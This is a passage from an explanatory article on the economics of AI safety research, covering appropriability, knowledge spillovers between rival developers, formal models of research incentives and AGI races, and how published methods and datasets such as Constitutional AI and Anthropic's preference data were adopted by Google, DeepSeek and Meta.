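# Appropriability of AI safety research and spillovers to rival developers

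## Why knowledge is hard to keep exclusive

Appropriability is the degree to which whoever pays for new knowledge can capture the gains from it. Economists took up the idea in the 1950s and 1960s to explain why private firms might spend too little on research. It matters for AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems behave as intended and resist misuse, because much of what one company learns about making its systems safe is just as useful to its competitors. Some of this research is done by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, which compete for the same customers.

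In a hypothetical case, AI developer A spends $10 million on a new alignment method, a way of training a model to do what its makers intend, and its researchers publish the method. The next month, engineers at a rival developer, B, read the paper, write their own version for a small fraction of the cost and use it on B's next model. B has broken no law, and A still has its method, but A has paid nearly all of the cost while B gets much of the benefit. B's gain is a knowledge spillover, a benefit that others get from a firm's research without paying for it.

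B can do this because knowledge is non-rival, meaning that one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else. Publication also makes it non-excludable, meaning that nobody can stop people who haven't paid from using it. Economists call a good with both properties a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives global examples of public goods and other types. A stable climate is a public good. Ocean fish stocks are non-excludable but rival, because a fish that one boat catches is gone for the next. A satellite network is non-rival, because it can serve another subscriber at no loss to the others, but it is excludable because its owner can refuse service. A cross-border oil reserve is both rival and excludable. An alignment method that A keeps in its own code is excludable like the satellite network, and publishing it makes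 it much closer to a public good like the climate.

The private return to research is what it earns the firm that pays for it, and the social return is what it is worth to everyone, that firm included. Suppose A's method is worth $4 million to A, in fewer failures and steadier customers, and $3 million to B. Suppose it also spares people outside both companies $10 million of harm, half from A's model and half from B's. The social return is then $17 million on an outlay of $10 million, and the work is worth doing. The private return is $4 million, so a company that looks only at its own accounts leaves it undone. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) states the general rule: benefits to outsiders raise the social return without raising the private one. (The sum leaves out customers who simply move from B to A. That is business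 stealing, a gain to one firm that is only a loss to another.)

### Nelson and Arrow

In his 1959 article *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*, the economist Richard Nelson argued that firms have too little incentive to fund basic research. A firm pays for research only if it expects the revenue to exceed the cost. If it can sell an invention for everything the invention is worth to society, it will do about the right amount of research. Basic research is different because its results mostly feed other research, often in fields where the firm sells nothing. Nelson gave the example of Louis Pasteur, who was studying chicken cholera when he gave a fresh, deadly culture to birds that had already survived a weak one. They stayed healthy, and Pasteur changed the direction of his work to find out why. A poultry business that had funded the experiments could have charged for very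 little of what came of them.

Nelson expected firms with a wide range of products to do more basic research, because an unforeseen result is more likely to fit something they sell. Du Pont let the chemist Wallace Carothers explore long-chain molecules without a product in mind, reasoning that almost any breakthrough in chemistry would be useful somewhere in the company.

Nelson also argued that the basic research companies already do is evidence that society would gain from more of it. A profit-seeking laboratory stops spending at the point where one more dollar brings in only a dollar. If society gains more from that last dollar than the laboratory does, further spending would benefit society. Nelson granted that the proof was not airtight, because it treats basic research as a uniform product that public and private laboratories make at comparable cost. He still saw a conflict of aims,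 because research goes fastest when findings circulate freely, while a company profits most by restricting them.

Three years later, Kenneth Arrow, also at RAND, made a more general argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). He treated invention as the production of information and gave three reasons why a competitive market would produce too little of it. First, research is risky, and firms cannot insure against failure without weakening their incentive to succeed. Second, the inventor can keep only part of the gains. Third, information costs the same to produce however many factories use it, so any price above the cost of passing it on prevents some worthwhile uses. He expected the shortfall to be worst for basic research.

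The paper's best-known argument is about selling information. A buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, but once the seller has shown it, the buyer has, as Arrow put it, "in effect acquired it without cost". If A explains its new alignment method to B, B no longer needs to buy it. If A refuses, B can only offer what such methods have been worth on average, which is too little for an excellent one. Arrow noted that the paradox disappears if the seller keeps enforceable rights over the use of the information. The National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999) points out that even a would-be buyer who walks away has learned the general nature of the discovery, and that a reputable seller thought it worth offering.

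Arrow doubted that law could make knowledge fully exclusive. Suppose long tests show that a certain metal resists high heat. Everyone who then uses the metal for that purpose is using the finding, as are an inventor who goes on to test related metals and that inventor's customers. A patent system that charged all of them would be impossibly complicated, and actual patent systems do not do so. Using information in production also tends to reveal it, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

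Even with perfect property rights, an inventor may not collect the full benefit of an invention. Arrow considered an invention that lowers a product's unit cost from c to c′ in a competitive industry, where the inventor can charge any royalty. If the saving is modest, the inventor sets the royalty at c − c′, the price to consumers stays at c, and the inventor collects the whole benefit. If the saving is drastic, the most profitable royalty brings the price below c, and consumers receive part of the benefit. The inventor's incentive therefore falls short of the social benefit by the most for the most important inventions.

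These arguments compare the market with an ideal allocation. Harold Demsetz objected in 1969 that falling short of an ideal does not show that any real alternative, such as government funding, would do better. Nelson reconsidered his own argument in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), where he calls it distorting to explain universities and public laboratories merely as repairs to a market that does not work. He also admits he was wrong to assume that nobody could patent basic scientific findings, since American courts have upheld patents on purified natural substances and isolated genes. He still thinks such patents are a bad idea because their holders can shut out competing researchers. Neither Demsetz's objection nor Nelson's undermines the narrower claim that a firm has less reason to produce a benefit it cannot charge for.

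### How firms hold on to the gains

Companies do pay for a great deal of research, so they must be recovering some of its value. Patents let them legally stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Secrecy keeps rivals from learning about the invention, and lead time lets a firm sell before rivals catch up. Firms also use complementary assets, which are the other things they need to profit from an invention, such as factories, a sales force or a service network. David Teece stressed these assets in a 1986 article on who profits from innovation. The same invention can be worth a great deal to a company that has them and little to one that does not.

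In *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research managers which of these means work. Their study, known as the Yale survey, got answers from 650 managers in 130 lines of manufacturing business. The managers rated each means from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), separately for new processes and new products.

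| Means of capture | Processes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.31 | 3.75 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |

Only a few industries rated patents highly. Drug makers gave product patents 6.5 and makers of organic chemicals gave them 6.1, while computer makers gave them 3.4. Levin and colleagues think the reason is that anyone can check whether two molecules are identical, but it is much harder to settle whether parts of two complex machines do the same work in the same way. Their sample left out firms without publicly traded securities, and patents may matter more to small start-ups that have little else to sell.

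Carnegie Mellon University ran a second survey in 1994, which Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) report in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*. They wrote to 3,240 industrial laboratories, received 1,478 responses and analysed 1,165 of them. They asked what share of innovations each method had effectively protected over the previous three years, rather than asking for a rating. For products, secrecy and lead time ranked highest, at just over 50% each, and patents ranked last among the main methods. For processes, secrecy ranked first and manufacturing capabilities second. Managers' most common reason for not patenting a recent invention was that rivals could legally invent around the patent. Many also objected to how much a patent application discloses.

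The largest change between the surveys was in secrecy. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. Secrecy ranked first or second as a way to protect product innovations in none of these industries in the Yale survey, but in 24 of them in the later one. They could not explain the change, but they observed that secrecy lets less knowledge spill over to others than any other means of protection.

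Both surveys are decades old and cover only manufacturing, so they are at best a rough guide to AI. But a training method is more like a production process than a product, since customers see the finished model and not how its maker trained it. If the pattern carries over, a developer that wanted to keep such a method to itself would rely on secrecy and a head start much more than on patents. Company A gave up secrecy when it published, and its head start lasted a month. Anything A still earns from the method comes largely from its customers and computing capacity, and perhaps its staff's know-how, which B cannot get from the paper.

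Stronger protection would not necessarily be better. Arrow pointed out that once information exists, the difficulty of keeping it exclusive is an advantage, because more people can use it. Levin and colleagues add that in fields where each advance builds on the last, strong rights over one step can block the next. Their example is the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, whose fast progress might have been impossible under strict protection. If developer A could stop developer B from using A's safety method, B's customers and everyone near them would be exposed to a less safe model.

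### Unpaid harm and unpaid knowledge

Discussions of AI safety often merge two market failures, or ways that markets leave society worse off than it could be. The first is harm to outsiders that a firm does not pay for, and the second is knowledge that outsiders use without paying. Environmental economists treat them separately. *What Do We Know About Environmental Innovation* (2019), from ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, explains that firms pollute too much because the public bears the damage, and do too little environmental research because others share the benefits.

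Knowledge spillovers and uncompensated harm to third parties can each occur without the other. Suppose developer A invents a filter that stops its model from helping swindlers, and can license it to every rival for its full value to them. Rivals then pay for all the knowledge they use. But the swindlers' victims are not customers of the developers buying the filter, and if neither A nor its rivals owe the victims anything, the filter will sell for less than it is worth to society. Now suppose instead that A finds a way to make its model answer faster. Slow answers harm only the users who pay for them, so there is no harm to third parties, but developer B can copy the method for free, and A may decide not to look for the next improvement.

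The alignment method example has both failures, and correcting only one is not enough. If A and B had to pay for all the harm their models do, but B could still copy the method, A would gain $4 million plus $5 million in avoided claims, which is less than the $10 million cost. If A could charge B for the method but neither paid for harm, B would pay at most $3 million, so A would gain at most $7 million. With both corrections, B would pay up to $8 million, because the method now saves B from claims too, and A could gain the full $17 million. One correction could be enough for a cheaper method, but the interaction between the two failures is general. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2004) find it in environmental policy in *A Tale of Two Market Failures*, and consider the combined failures a strong reason to use several policies together.

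### In what sense AI safety is a public good

AI safety research comes in several kinds. Alignment researchers look for ways to make models pursue the goals their makers intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's inner workings to explain its outputs. Evaluation researchers build tests for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, and robustness researchers try to keep models reliable when inputs are strange or hostile. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and access limits that developers add to a finished model to block misuse.

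Several international groups have called AI safety, or something close to it, a global public good, but they do not all have the same thing in mind. Blomquist and colleagues compare four documents from 2024:

- The Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety applies the term to technical safety measures, such as safety protocols and ways of verifying them.
- The Manhattan Declaration, which Yoshua Bengio and other AI experts put forward, applies it to scientific understanding of what AI can do and what risks it brings.
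- A working report by Wang, Jia and others applies it to the capacity to govern AI.
- A United Nations advisory body includes all of these, along with institutions and the infrastructure for developing AI.

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish the good, safe and controllable AI systems, from the tools that help provide it. The benefits of such systems reach people who contributed nothing. Some of the tools are ordinary private goods, because a chip or a specialist busy on one project is not available for another. Knowledge from safety research is often non-rival and hard to keep exclusive. But some safety techniques are so closely tied to the systems' power that governments may want to keep them from other countries.

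Blomquist and colleagues argue that markets may supply too little safety because companies bear the costs but cannot capture all the benefits. This is right, but it combines both market failures, since the benefits that A fails to capture include B's free use of its method as well as the prevention of accidents that would harm strangers. Their claim that safety knowledge eventually spreads through the field is more open to doubt. They point to interpretability and robustness, and to the custom among AI researchers of posting papers and code openly. But openness is a custom rather than a property of the knowledge, so a company that stops publishing can keep a method exclusive for as long as its staff stay quiet and its rivals fail to find it on their own.

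## How spillovers weaken the incentive to invest

In the earlier example, developer A had to decide whether to do one $10 million project. Most companies instead decide how much safety research to do, and they expect competitors to use some of it. A small model shows how that expectation changes the amount they do. Its developers, like those in the example, care only about their own profits.

### A model with leaky research

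Suppose n developers compete for the same customers. Each chooses an effort, x, the amount of safety research it does, and pays x²/2 for it. Because the cost grows with the square of x, each unit of research costs more than the one before, as it would if a company hired the most suitable people and tried its most promising ideas first. At effort x, a little more research costs x per unit.

The spillover rate, β, is the share of one developer's research effort that benefits a rival as if the rival had done the research itself. It ranges from 0, where nothing leaks, to 1, where everything does. If β is 0.5, ten units of research by developer A help developer B as much as five units of B's own. Each developer's safety is its own effort plus β times the sum of its rivals' efforts.

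Two more quantities, v and r, link safety to profit. A developer gains v for each unit of its own safety, because a safer model fails less often and attracts customers. It loses r for each unit of its rivals' average safety, because customers compare suppliers and some switch to the rivals, an effect known as business stealing.

Now let A do one more unit of research. Its own safety goes up by 1, which earns it v. Each rival's safety goes up by β, so the rivals' average also goes up by β, and A loses rβ. The unit brings A a net gain of v − rβ, and A keeps adding research until a further unit would cost that much. Every developer is in the same position, so each chooses

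x = v − rβ

In this model, leakage reduces effort only when there is also rivalry. If r is zero, a developer chooses x = v however much other developers learn, because their learning doesn't harm it. With rivalry, A reduces its effort because B could use A's research to win A's customers.

Next, suppose that the developers set their efforts together to maximise their total profit, still ignoring everyone else. One unit of effort at A adds 1 unit of safety at A and β at each of the n − 1 others, which makes 1 + β(n − 1) units across the industry. Each unit of safety earns v for the developer that has it and costs the other developers r between them, so the industry as a whole keeps v − r. The effort that maximises industry profit is therefore

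x = (v − r)(1 + β(n − 1))

Finally, let a unit of safety at any developer be worth s to society, counting the developers, their customers and the people whom an unsafe model might harm. The best effort for society is then

x = s(1 + β(n − 1))

The table shows the results of these formulas for four developers, using the hypothetical values v = 1, r = 0.6 and s = 2. The last column gives the safety each developer ends up with when all four choose their own effort.

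| Spillover rate β | Effort each developer chooses | Effort that maximises industry profit | Best effort for society | Safety when developers choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.75 |
| 2/3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 8 | 1.6 |

At β = 0.5, each developer does 0.7 units of research, although all four would earn more if each did 1.0. The socially optimal amount is 5. An agreement among the developers could raise research from 0.7 to 1.0 but no further, because most of the benefit from further research would go to people outside the industry.

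Even without spillovers, the developers do only half as much safety research as would be best for society, because they can't charge outsiders for benefits such as avoided harm. Spillovers widen the shortfall in two ways. They reduce how much research each developer chooses to do, and they raise the amount worth doing, because each piece of research now improves four models instead of one. At β = 1, the developers do a twentieth of the best amount.

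### Too much research for the industry, or too little

When β is below 1/3, developers do more safety research than would maximize the industry's total profit, and when β is above 1/3, they do less. For example, if β is again 0.5 and A does one more unit of research, B's safety rises by half a unit, which earns B 0.5. But B's competitors also become safer, A by 1 unit and developers C and D by half a unit each. This average rise of two thirds of a unit reduces B's profit by 0.4, so B is 0.1 better off overall, as are C and D. A ignores the other developers' combined gain of 0.3, so it stops at 0.7 instead of 1.0.

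With β = 0, B learns nothing from A's extra unit and faces a safer competitor, which leaves B 0.2 worse off. The three rivals together lose 0.6, and A ignores that loss too. All four developers then spend heavily to win customers from one another. Each does 1.0 units of research and ends up 0.1 worse off than if nobody had done any. If each did 0.4 units instead, each would be 0.08 better off than with no research, so they would have good reason to agree to do less. Such an agreement would hurt society, because the socially best level at β = 0 is 2 units, and 1.0 is closer to that than 0.4.

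In general the threshold is at

β = r / (r + (v − r)(n − 1))

It falls as the number of developers grows. With the same v and r, it is 0.6 for two developers and about 0.14 for ten, because a leak to more developers creates more benefit that the developer it came from ignores. Stronger rivalry raises it.

### Less effort can still mean more safety

When economists say that spillovers weaken incentives, they are referring to effort. The people who use AI systems care about safety, which in the model can rise even as effort falls. As β rises from 0 to 0.5, each developer cuts its effort from 1.0 to 0.7 but also benefits from half of the other three developers' effort, so its safety rises from 1.0 to 1.75. Safety peaks at 1.8 when β = 2/3. Beyond that point the fall in effort outweighs the gain from sharing, but even with complete leakage (β = 1) each developer's safety is 1.6, compared with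 1.0 when nothing leaks.

Sharing also lowers the cost of safety. Without leakage, a developer that wanted a safety level of 1.75 would have to do all 1.75 units itself, at a cost of about 1.53. With β = 0.5, it reaches the same level by doing 0.7 units, at a cost of about 0.25.

Michael Spence's *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984), on which much of the later work builds, models firms that do research to lower their production costs. Each firm's progress depends on its own spending plus a fraction of every other firm's. Spillovers reduce what a firm is willing to spend, but they also reduce what the industry must spend to lower costs by a given amount. Spence concluded that an industry with high spillovers could perform very well if a subsidy restored the incentive to invest. Preventing spillovers would also restore the incentive, but every firm would then have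 to repeat the others' work.

The same goes for the four developers. If none of them could use the others' research, each would raise its effort from 0.7 to 1.0 but end up with a less safe model. A subsidy of 4.3 per unit of effort would instead raise each developer's effort from 0.7 to 5, the best level for society, and its model's safety from 1.75 to 12.5.

### When joint research raises effort

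The values of v and r in the four-developer model are assumptions. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) derives similar incentives from how firms compete for sales. In its model, two firms make the same product. Each firm's unit cost falls by its own research plus β times its rival's, and research becomes steadily more expensive, as above. The firms first choose how much research to do and then, knowing the results, how much to produce. The price falls as their combined output rises.

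At the production stage, a firm's output depends on its own research multiplied by 2 − β and its rival's research multiplied by 2β − 1. When β is below 0.5, the second multiplier is negative, so the rival's research hurts the firm. This happens because the research lowers the rival's costs by more than the firm's own, and the rival expands. When β is above 0.5, enough of the rival's research leaks for the firm to benefit from it.

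This is why d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's threshold for cooperation lies at β = 0.5. Firms that set their research budgets together consider how each one's research affects the other, so they do less research than they would separately if it harms the other firm and more if it helps. Applied to two firms with v = 2 and r = 1, the four-developer formulas give 2 − β for separate choices and 1 + β for joint ones. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin compare these two terms to find their threshold.

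Their full solutions are a little longer. Write m for the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the initial unit cost, b for how steeply the price falls as output grows, and γ for how quickly research becomes expensive. Each firm's research is then

- m(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)) if the firms compete throughout
- m(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²) if they set research jointly and then compete for sales.

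d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also consider two firms that cooperate in production as well, like a monopoly. The next table applies their formulas with m = 1, b = 1 and γ = 2, which are again hypothetical values.

| Arrangement | Research per firm at β = 0.2 | Research per firm at β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Competing in research and sales | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Joint research, competing for sales | 0.16 | 0.31 |
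| Joint research and joint production | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Best for society | 0.47 | 2.37 |

When little research leaks, the competing firms do the most research of the three arrangements. The 1988 article put the monopoly ahead in this case because of a reversed inequality, which d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected in an erratum. When much research leaks, the competing firms do the least, and the monopoly does the most because it keeps more of the value its research creates. The monopoly's customers are still worse off than under joint research alone. At β = 0.8, the two firms together sell 1.04 units if they cooperate only on research and 0.84 if they cooperate on everything.

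The case for joint safety research thus depends on β. In their erratum, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expected β to be higher for general research, done well before any product exists, than for development of a specific product. An alignment method that works on any large language model is closer to general research, while a filter tuned to one company's product is closer to development. They also expected β to be higher where firms sell standardised goods. Firms that cooperate can raise β among themselves, up to 1 if they merge their laboratories.

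The paper calls its analysis very partial. It assumes two identical firms, linear demand and no uncertainty about whether research will succeed, so the 0.5 figure need not hold in other markets. The same reasoning gives 1/3 in the four-developer example.

### The measured gap in other industries

Economists have tried to measure how far social returns to research exceed private ones. This is difficult mainly because a firm's research both helps other firms, which learn from it, and hurts them by taking their customers. A study that measures only the combined effect may find little even when both effects are large.

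*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) separates how much companies learn from each other's research from how much business they lose to it. The paper uses data on publicly traded American companies from the early 1980s to 2001. It treats two companies as close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the market if they sell in the same industries. A company that shares a technology with a big research spender but sells something else can learn from it without losing customers to it, while one that sells the same thing using different technology can lose customers and learn nothing in return. Comparing such cases shows how large each effect is.

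The closeness measure runs from 0 to 1. If one company has all its patents in one class and another splits its patents evenly between that class and a second one, their closeness in technology is about 0.71. For each company, the economists multiplied every other firm's accumulated research spending by its closeness to that company and added up the results. The total was the pool of research the company could learn from. They built a second pool the same way, using closeness in sales, and then estimated how each pool affected the company's market value, patents, productivity and research spending.

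Bloom and colleagues found that the learning effect was much larger, and that the social return to research was at least twice the private return. Smaller firms' research had lower social returns, because more of it was in niches where few other firms could use the results.

*Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2019) followed up the earlier study with three decades of data, covering 1,985 companies instead of 705. Its financial data ran to 2015, but its patent data stopped in 2006. It estimated a social return of 58%, about four times the private return of 14%. Learning effects rose during the digital technology boom of 1995–2004, but by the end of the study period they were about as large as in the mid-1980s.

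The arithmetic behind these percentages appears in an earlier version by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*. Consider one more dollar in a typical company's stock of research:

- The company's own output rises by about 3.5 cents a year.
- Other companies' output rises by about 54 cents a year, because they learn from the research.
- The company also takes about 10 cents' worth of output a year from its rivals.

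The social return is the sum of the first two amounts, 57.7 cents. It excludes the 10 cents, which is business stealing. The private return is the company's own 3.5 cents plus the 10 cents from rivals, which comes to 13.6 cents using unrounded figures. On these figures, about three quarters of what a company earns from research is business stealing. The same paper gives the social and private returns in the 2013 study as 55.0% and 20.7%.

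These figures depend on some strong simplifications. The calculation treats all companies as equally large and equally close to one another, and it assumes that half of the value a company loses to its rivals' research is lost output, with the rest due to lower prices. Demand could also distort the results, since a surge in demand for a technology could make every company in the field both do more research and grow more productive, which would look like learning. To address this, the economists used changes in state and federal tax credits, which make research cheaper for some companies than for others regardless of demand. With this correction, the apparent effect of learning on market value fell by about two thirds, while its effect on productivity, from which the social return comes, was slightly larger.

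The estimates cover all kinds of research at publicly traded companies with at least one patent, so they provide little evidence about the size of the gap for AI safety. They do suggest that in ordinary commercial research, other firms gain far more than the company that pays. Because the estimates count only output, they leave out any harm that research prevents to people who neither make nor buy the product. Preventing that harm could be the largest benefit of safety research.

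A large gap between social and private returns also does not prove that spillovers discourage research. In the four-developer model, a developer with no rivals to fear does the same amount of research no matter how much of it leaks, although each leak raises the social return. Marco Ceccagnoli, an economist who tested a model of imitation on the 1994 Carnegie Mellon survey, points out that many studies have found large spillovers but researchers disagree on whether they lower the incentive to do research. The answer seems to depend partly on who the rivals are. Ceccagnoli found that imitation by innovative rivals discourages a firm less when more of its other rivals do not innovate. This helps frontier developers less, because their closest competitors all do their own research.

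Lucking and colleagues found that companies tended to do more research, relative to their sales, when firms close to them in technology or in the market did more. The link for technology weakened over time and was indistinguishable from zero in the last years of their data. But this result concerns research that reaches a company from other firms, while the disincentive in the four-developer model comes from a developer's own research reaching its rivals.

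### The prize for being first

Developers may also neglect safety because they are racing each other, even when copying plays no part. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm in the model divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk that AGI leads to catastrophe but delays its arrival.

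In this race model, investing in safety lowers a developer's chance of winning. If nobody could copy anything (β = 0), the disincentive from leakage in the four-developer model would disappear, and each developer would raise its effort to 1.0. Firms in the race model would still neglect safety, because researchers and chips that work on safety are not available for speed. Better protection for safety research would therefore not correct the neglect caused by the race, and a smaller prize for coming first would not stop safety methods from leaking.

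In the leakage model at β = 0.5, going from four developers to eight raises each one's safety from 1.75 to 3.15, because each can draw on the research of seven others instead of three. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, however, find that splitting the industry among more firms makes it faster and more dangerous, as each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. The results differ partly because they divide a fixed pool of resources among more firms, whereas each new developer in the leakage model brings research of its own.

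Their most surprising result is that firms may keep racing towards AGI even when they expect it to make them worse off. In a simplified example with hypothetical numbers, the winner's prize is worth 100, and AGI brings a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 100 and makes the prize worthless. With two equally matched firms, each has a 35% chance of collecting the prize, worth 35 on average, and an expected loss of 30 from catastrophe, so it expects to gain 5. With four firms, each one's chance of the prize is worth only 17.5, so it expects to lose 12.5. But a firm that drops out while the other three carry on still bears the expected loss of 30 and gives up any chance of the prize, so it stays in. As Dziuda puts it in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

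In this example the change comes between two firms and four. The full model, where the risk of catastrophe depends on what the firms choose, also has a critical market size, beyond which firms race even though they expect AGI to harm them. Giving firms more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to the University of Chicago's account, extra resources can make a race with few firms safer because the firms put some of them into safety, so limiting computing power could make such a race less safe.

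Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can gain by committing to a slower and safer approach if its rivals believe the commitment, because they then slow down too. This gives a company a selfish reason to support rules that bind the whole industry. A cautious government project could have a similar effect on private firms.

Firms can be this reckless even if they value survival more than victory. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models players who decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology before using it to compete. Tighter restrictions make a catastrophe less likely but the technology less useful in the contest. If the most reckless player gets a big enough advantage, players may develop the technology recklessly even when a catastrophe would harm them much more than winning would benefit them.

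The two mechanisms can work against each other. Writers in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argue that rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer AI advances, so a leading company often speeds up its competitors. They also see few network effects, which would help a first mover stay ahead by making its product more useful as more people use it. If they are right, β is high and the prize for being first is smaller than companies think. That would weaken the race only if the companies agreed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that firms believe the prize is enormous, and this belief would drive them just as hard if it were mistaken.

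### What the model assumes

The four-developer model leaves out racing, so its developers can spend on safety without losing speed. A real developer that feels hurried would probably spend less on safety than the formulas predict. The model also assumes that all four developers are equally large and equally good at research.

Another simplification is that every unit of safety is worth the same to a developer, however safe its model already is. Suppose instead that the value of a further unit starts at 1 and falls by 0.2 with each unit the developer has. With no leakage, each developer then chooses an effort of 0.83. With β = 0.5 it chooses 0.47, compared with 0.7 in the original version, because its rivals' research already gives it much of the safety it would otherwise have produced itself. This is ordinary free-riding, and it would happen even if the developers did not compete for customers.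 Safety still rises with leakage, from 0.83 to 1.17, but by less than in the original version.

The spillover rate is also fixed in the model, whereas a real company partly controls it by choosing what to publish. In the model, B receives its share of A's research at no cost. In practice, B would need absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use what others have discovered, which depends on B's own research.

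For AI, the most important assumption is that r is positive, meaning that A is worse off when its rival B is safer. This is plausible where customers can compare products. A bank choosing between two models may well pick the one that makes fewer dangerous mistakes, which gives A a reason to keep its method from B. The assumption is much less plausible for catastrophes. If B's model caused a disaster, A would suffer along with everyone else, as every firm does in the race model, and even a smaller accident at B might damage the public's trust in A. For research that prevents such events, r could be negative, and A would gain when B copied its work.

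If r is negative, spillovers increase safety effort instead of reducing it. With r = −0.2 and the other values as before, a developer's chosen effort rises from 1.0 when nothing leaks to 1.1 at β = 0.5 and 1.2 at β = 1. A company would then hurt itself by keeping its methods secret. Each developer would still do far less than the 5 units that would be best for society at β = 0.5, because it would consider only the harm to itself.

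## How safety methods reach competitors

In the four-developer model, a fixed share of each developer's research reaches its rivals immediately and for free. In practice, knowledge spreads by several routes, which differ in what they carry, how long they take and what they cost the receiver. A rival can read a paper, download a dataset, hire the researchers, or train its own model on answers from a competitor's product.

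Other industries offer a rough guide to the timing. In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and detailed knowledge of how a new product or process worked generally reached them within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the lag after which citations to scientific papers are most frequent. Between firms, this lag averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. The figures are compatible because a company can know about a finding long before it builds on it.

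### Published methods

Constitutional AI is one of the easier safety methods to trace from its developer to competitors. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published it in December 2022 as a variation on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains its model to produce the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, the model first uses a written list of principles to criticise and rewrite its own harmful answers, then learns from the improved versions. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and the developer uses those judgements for further training. The paper gives any reader the full method, and a developer that follows it needs far fewer people to label harmful answers.

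A year later, in its December 2023 report on the first Gemini models, Google described using a method loosely based on Constitutional AI, with its own content policies as the principles. Google also reported that its overall approach dealt with most of the harmful text outputs it had identified in one of the models, without a noticeable loss of helpfulness.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek followed in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company checked answers to mathematics and coding problems automatically wherever it could. For more general questions, where no such check exists, it used "the constitutional AI approach", with DeepSeek-V3 voting on the quality of answers. DeepSeek tested the model as a judge on RewardBench, which involves picking the better of two answers. Taking the majority of six votes instead of a single verdict raised its score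 on the safety questions from 87.0 to 89.5.

That score measures how well the model recognises a safe answer, not how safely it behaves. DeepSeek reports that the method brought a significant gain in "subjective evaluations" but gives no figure. Its main table of results for the finished chat model covers English, coding, mathematics and Chinese, and includes no test of whether the model refuses harmful requests. DeepSeek clearly used Anthropic's method, but it is unknown how much safer this made its model.

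Even a fully published safety method can be expensive to apply well. In December 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports experiments that applied this kind of training to openly available models, using the written reasoning of one model, the teacher, to train another. The trained model's safety depended on the teacher, and a larger or more capable teacher did not reliably produce a safer model. The teacher also affected general usefulness, and when it was a small DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), even the most capable model trained lost about half of its usefulness. Developers with free access to the paper therefore still needed a good teacher and enough trials to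 find one.

### Released data

A dataset saves a competitor more work than a paper does, because someone else has already paid the people who produced it. In April 2022 Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless data, a large set of paired answers marked to show which one a person preferred. Fifteen months later, Meta listed the data among its training sources in *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of openly available models.

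Meta used the data to train reward models, which score answers during RLHF. Of the 2,919,326 comparisons Meta collected, 122,387 came from Anthropic's Helpful set and 43,966 from its Harmless set, together about 6%. Just under half were Meta's own. Meta trained its safety reward model on all of the Harmless data, all of its own safety comparisons, and a small share of helpfulness data.

Meta first used outside data to get started while it collected its own. It kept the outside data because it saw no harm in doing so and thought the extra variety might make the reward models more reliable and harder for the chat model to exploit. But outside data could not replace Meta's own. A reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the answers it must score differ from those it learned from, so Meta gathered new comparisons as its chat model changed. Meta's examples were also much longer, averaging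 about 800 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 150 in the Harmless set. At an earlier stage of training, where the model learns from written examples of good answers, Meta set aside millions of outside examples and got better results from 27,540 of its own.

Meta borrowed a finding from Anthropic as well as comparison data. Anthropic's researchers had observed that helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one reward model to score both. Meta cited this work and trained a separate reward model for each. The finding may have been as useful to Meta as the data, although counts of borrowed data don't include it.

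### What adoption proves

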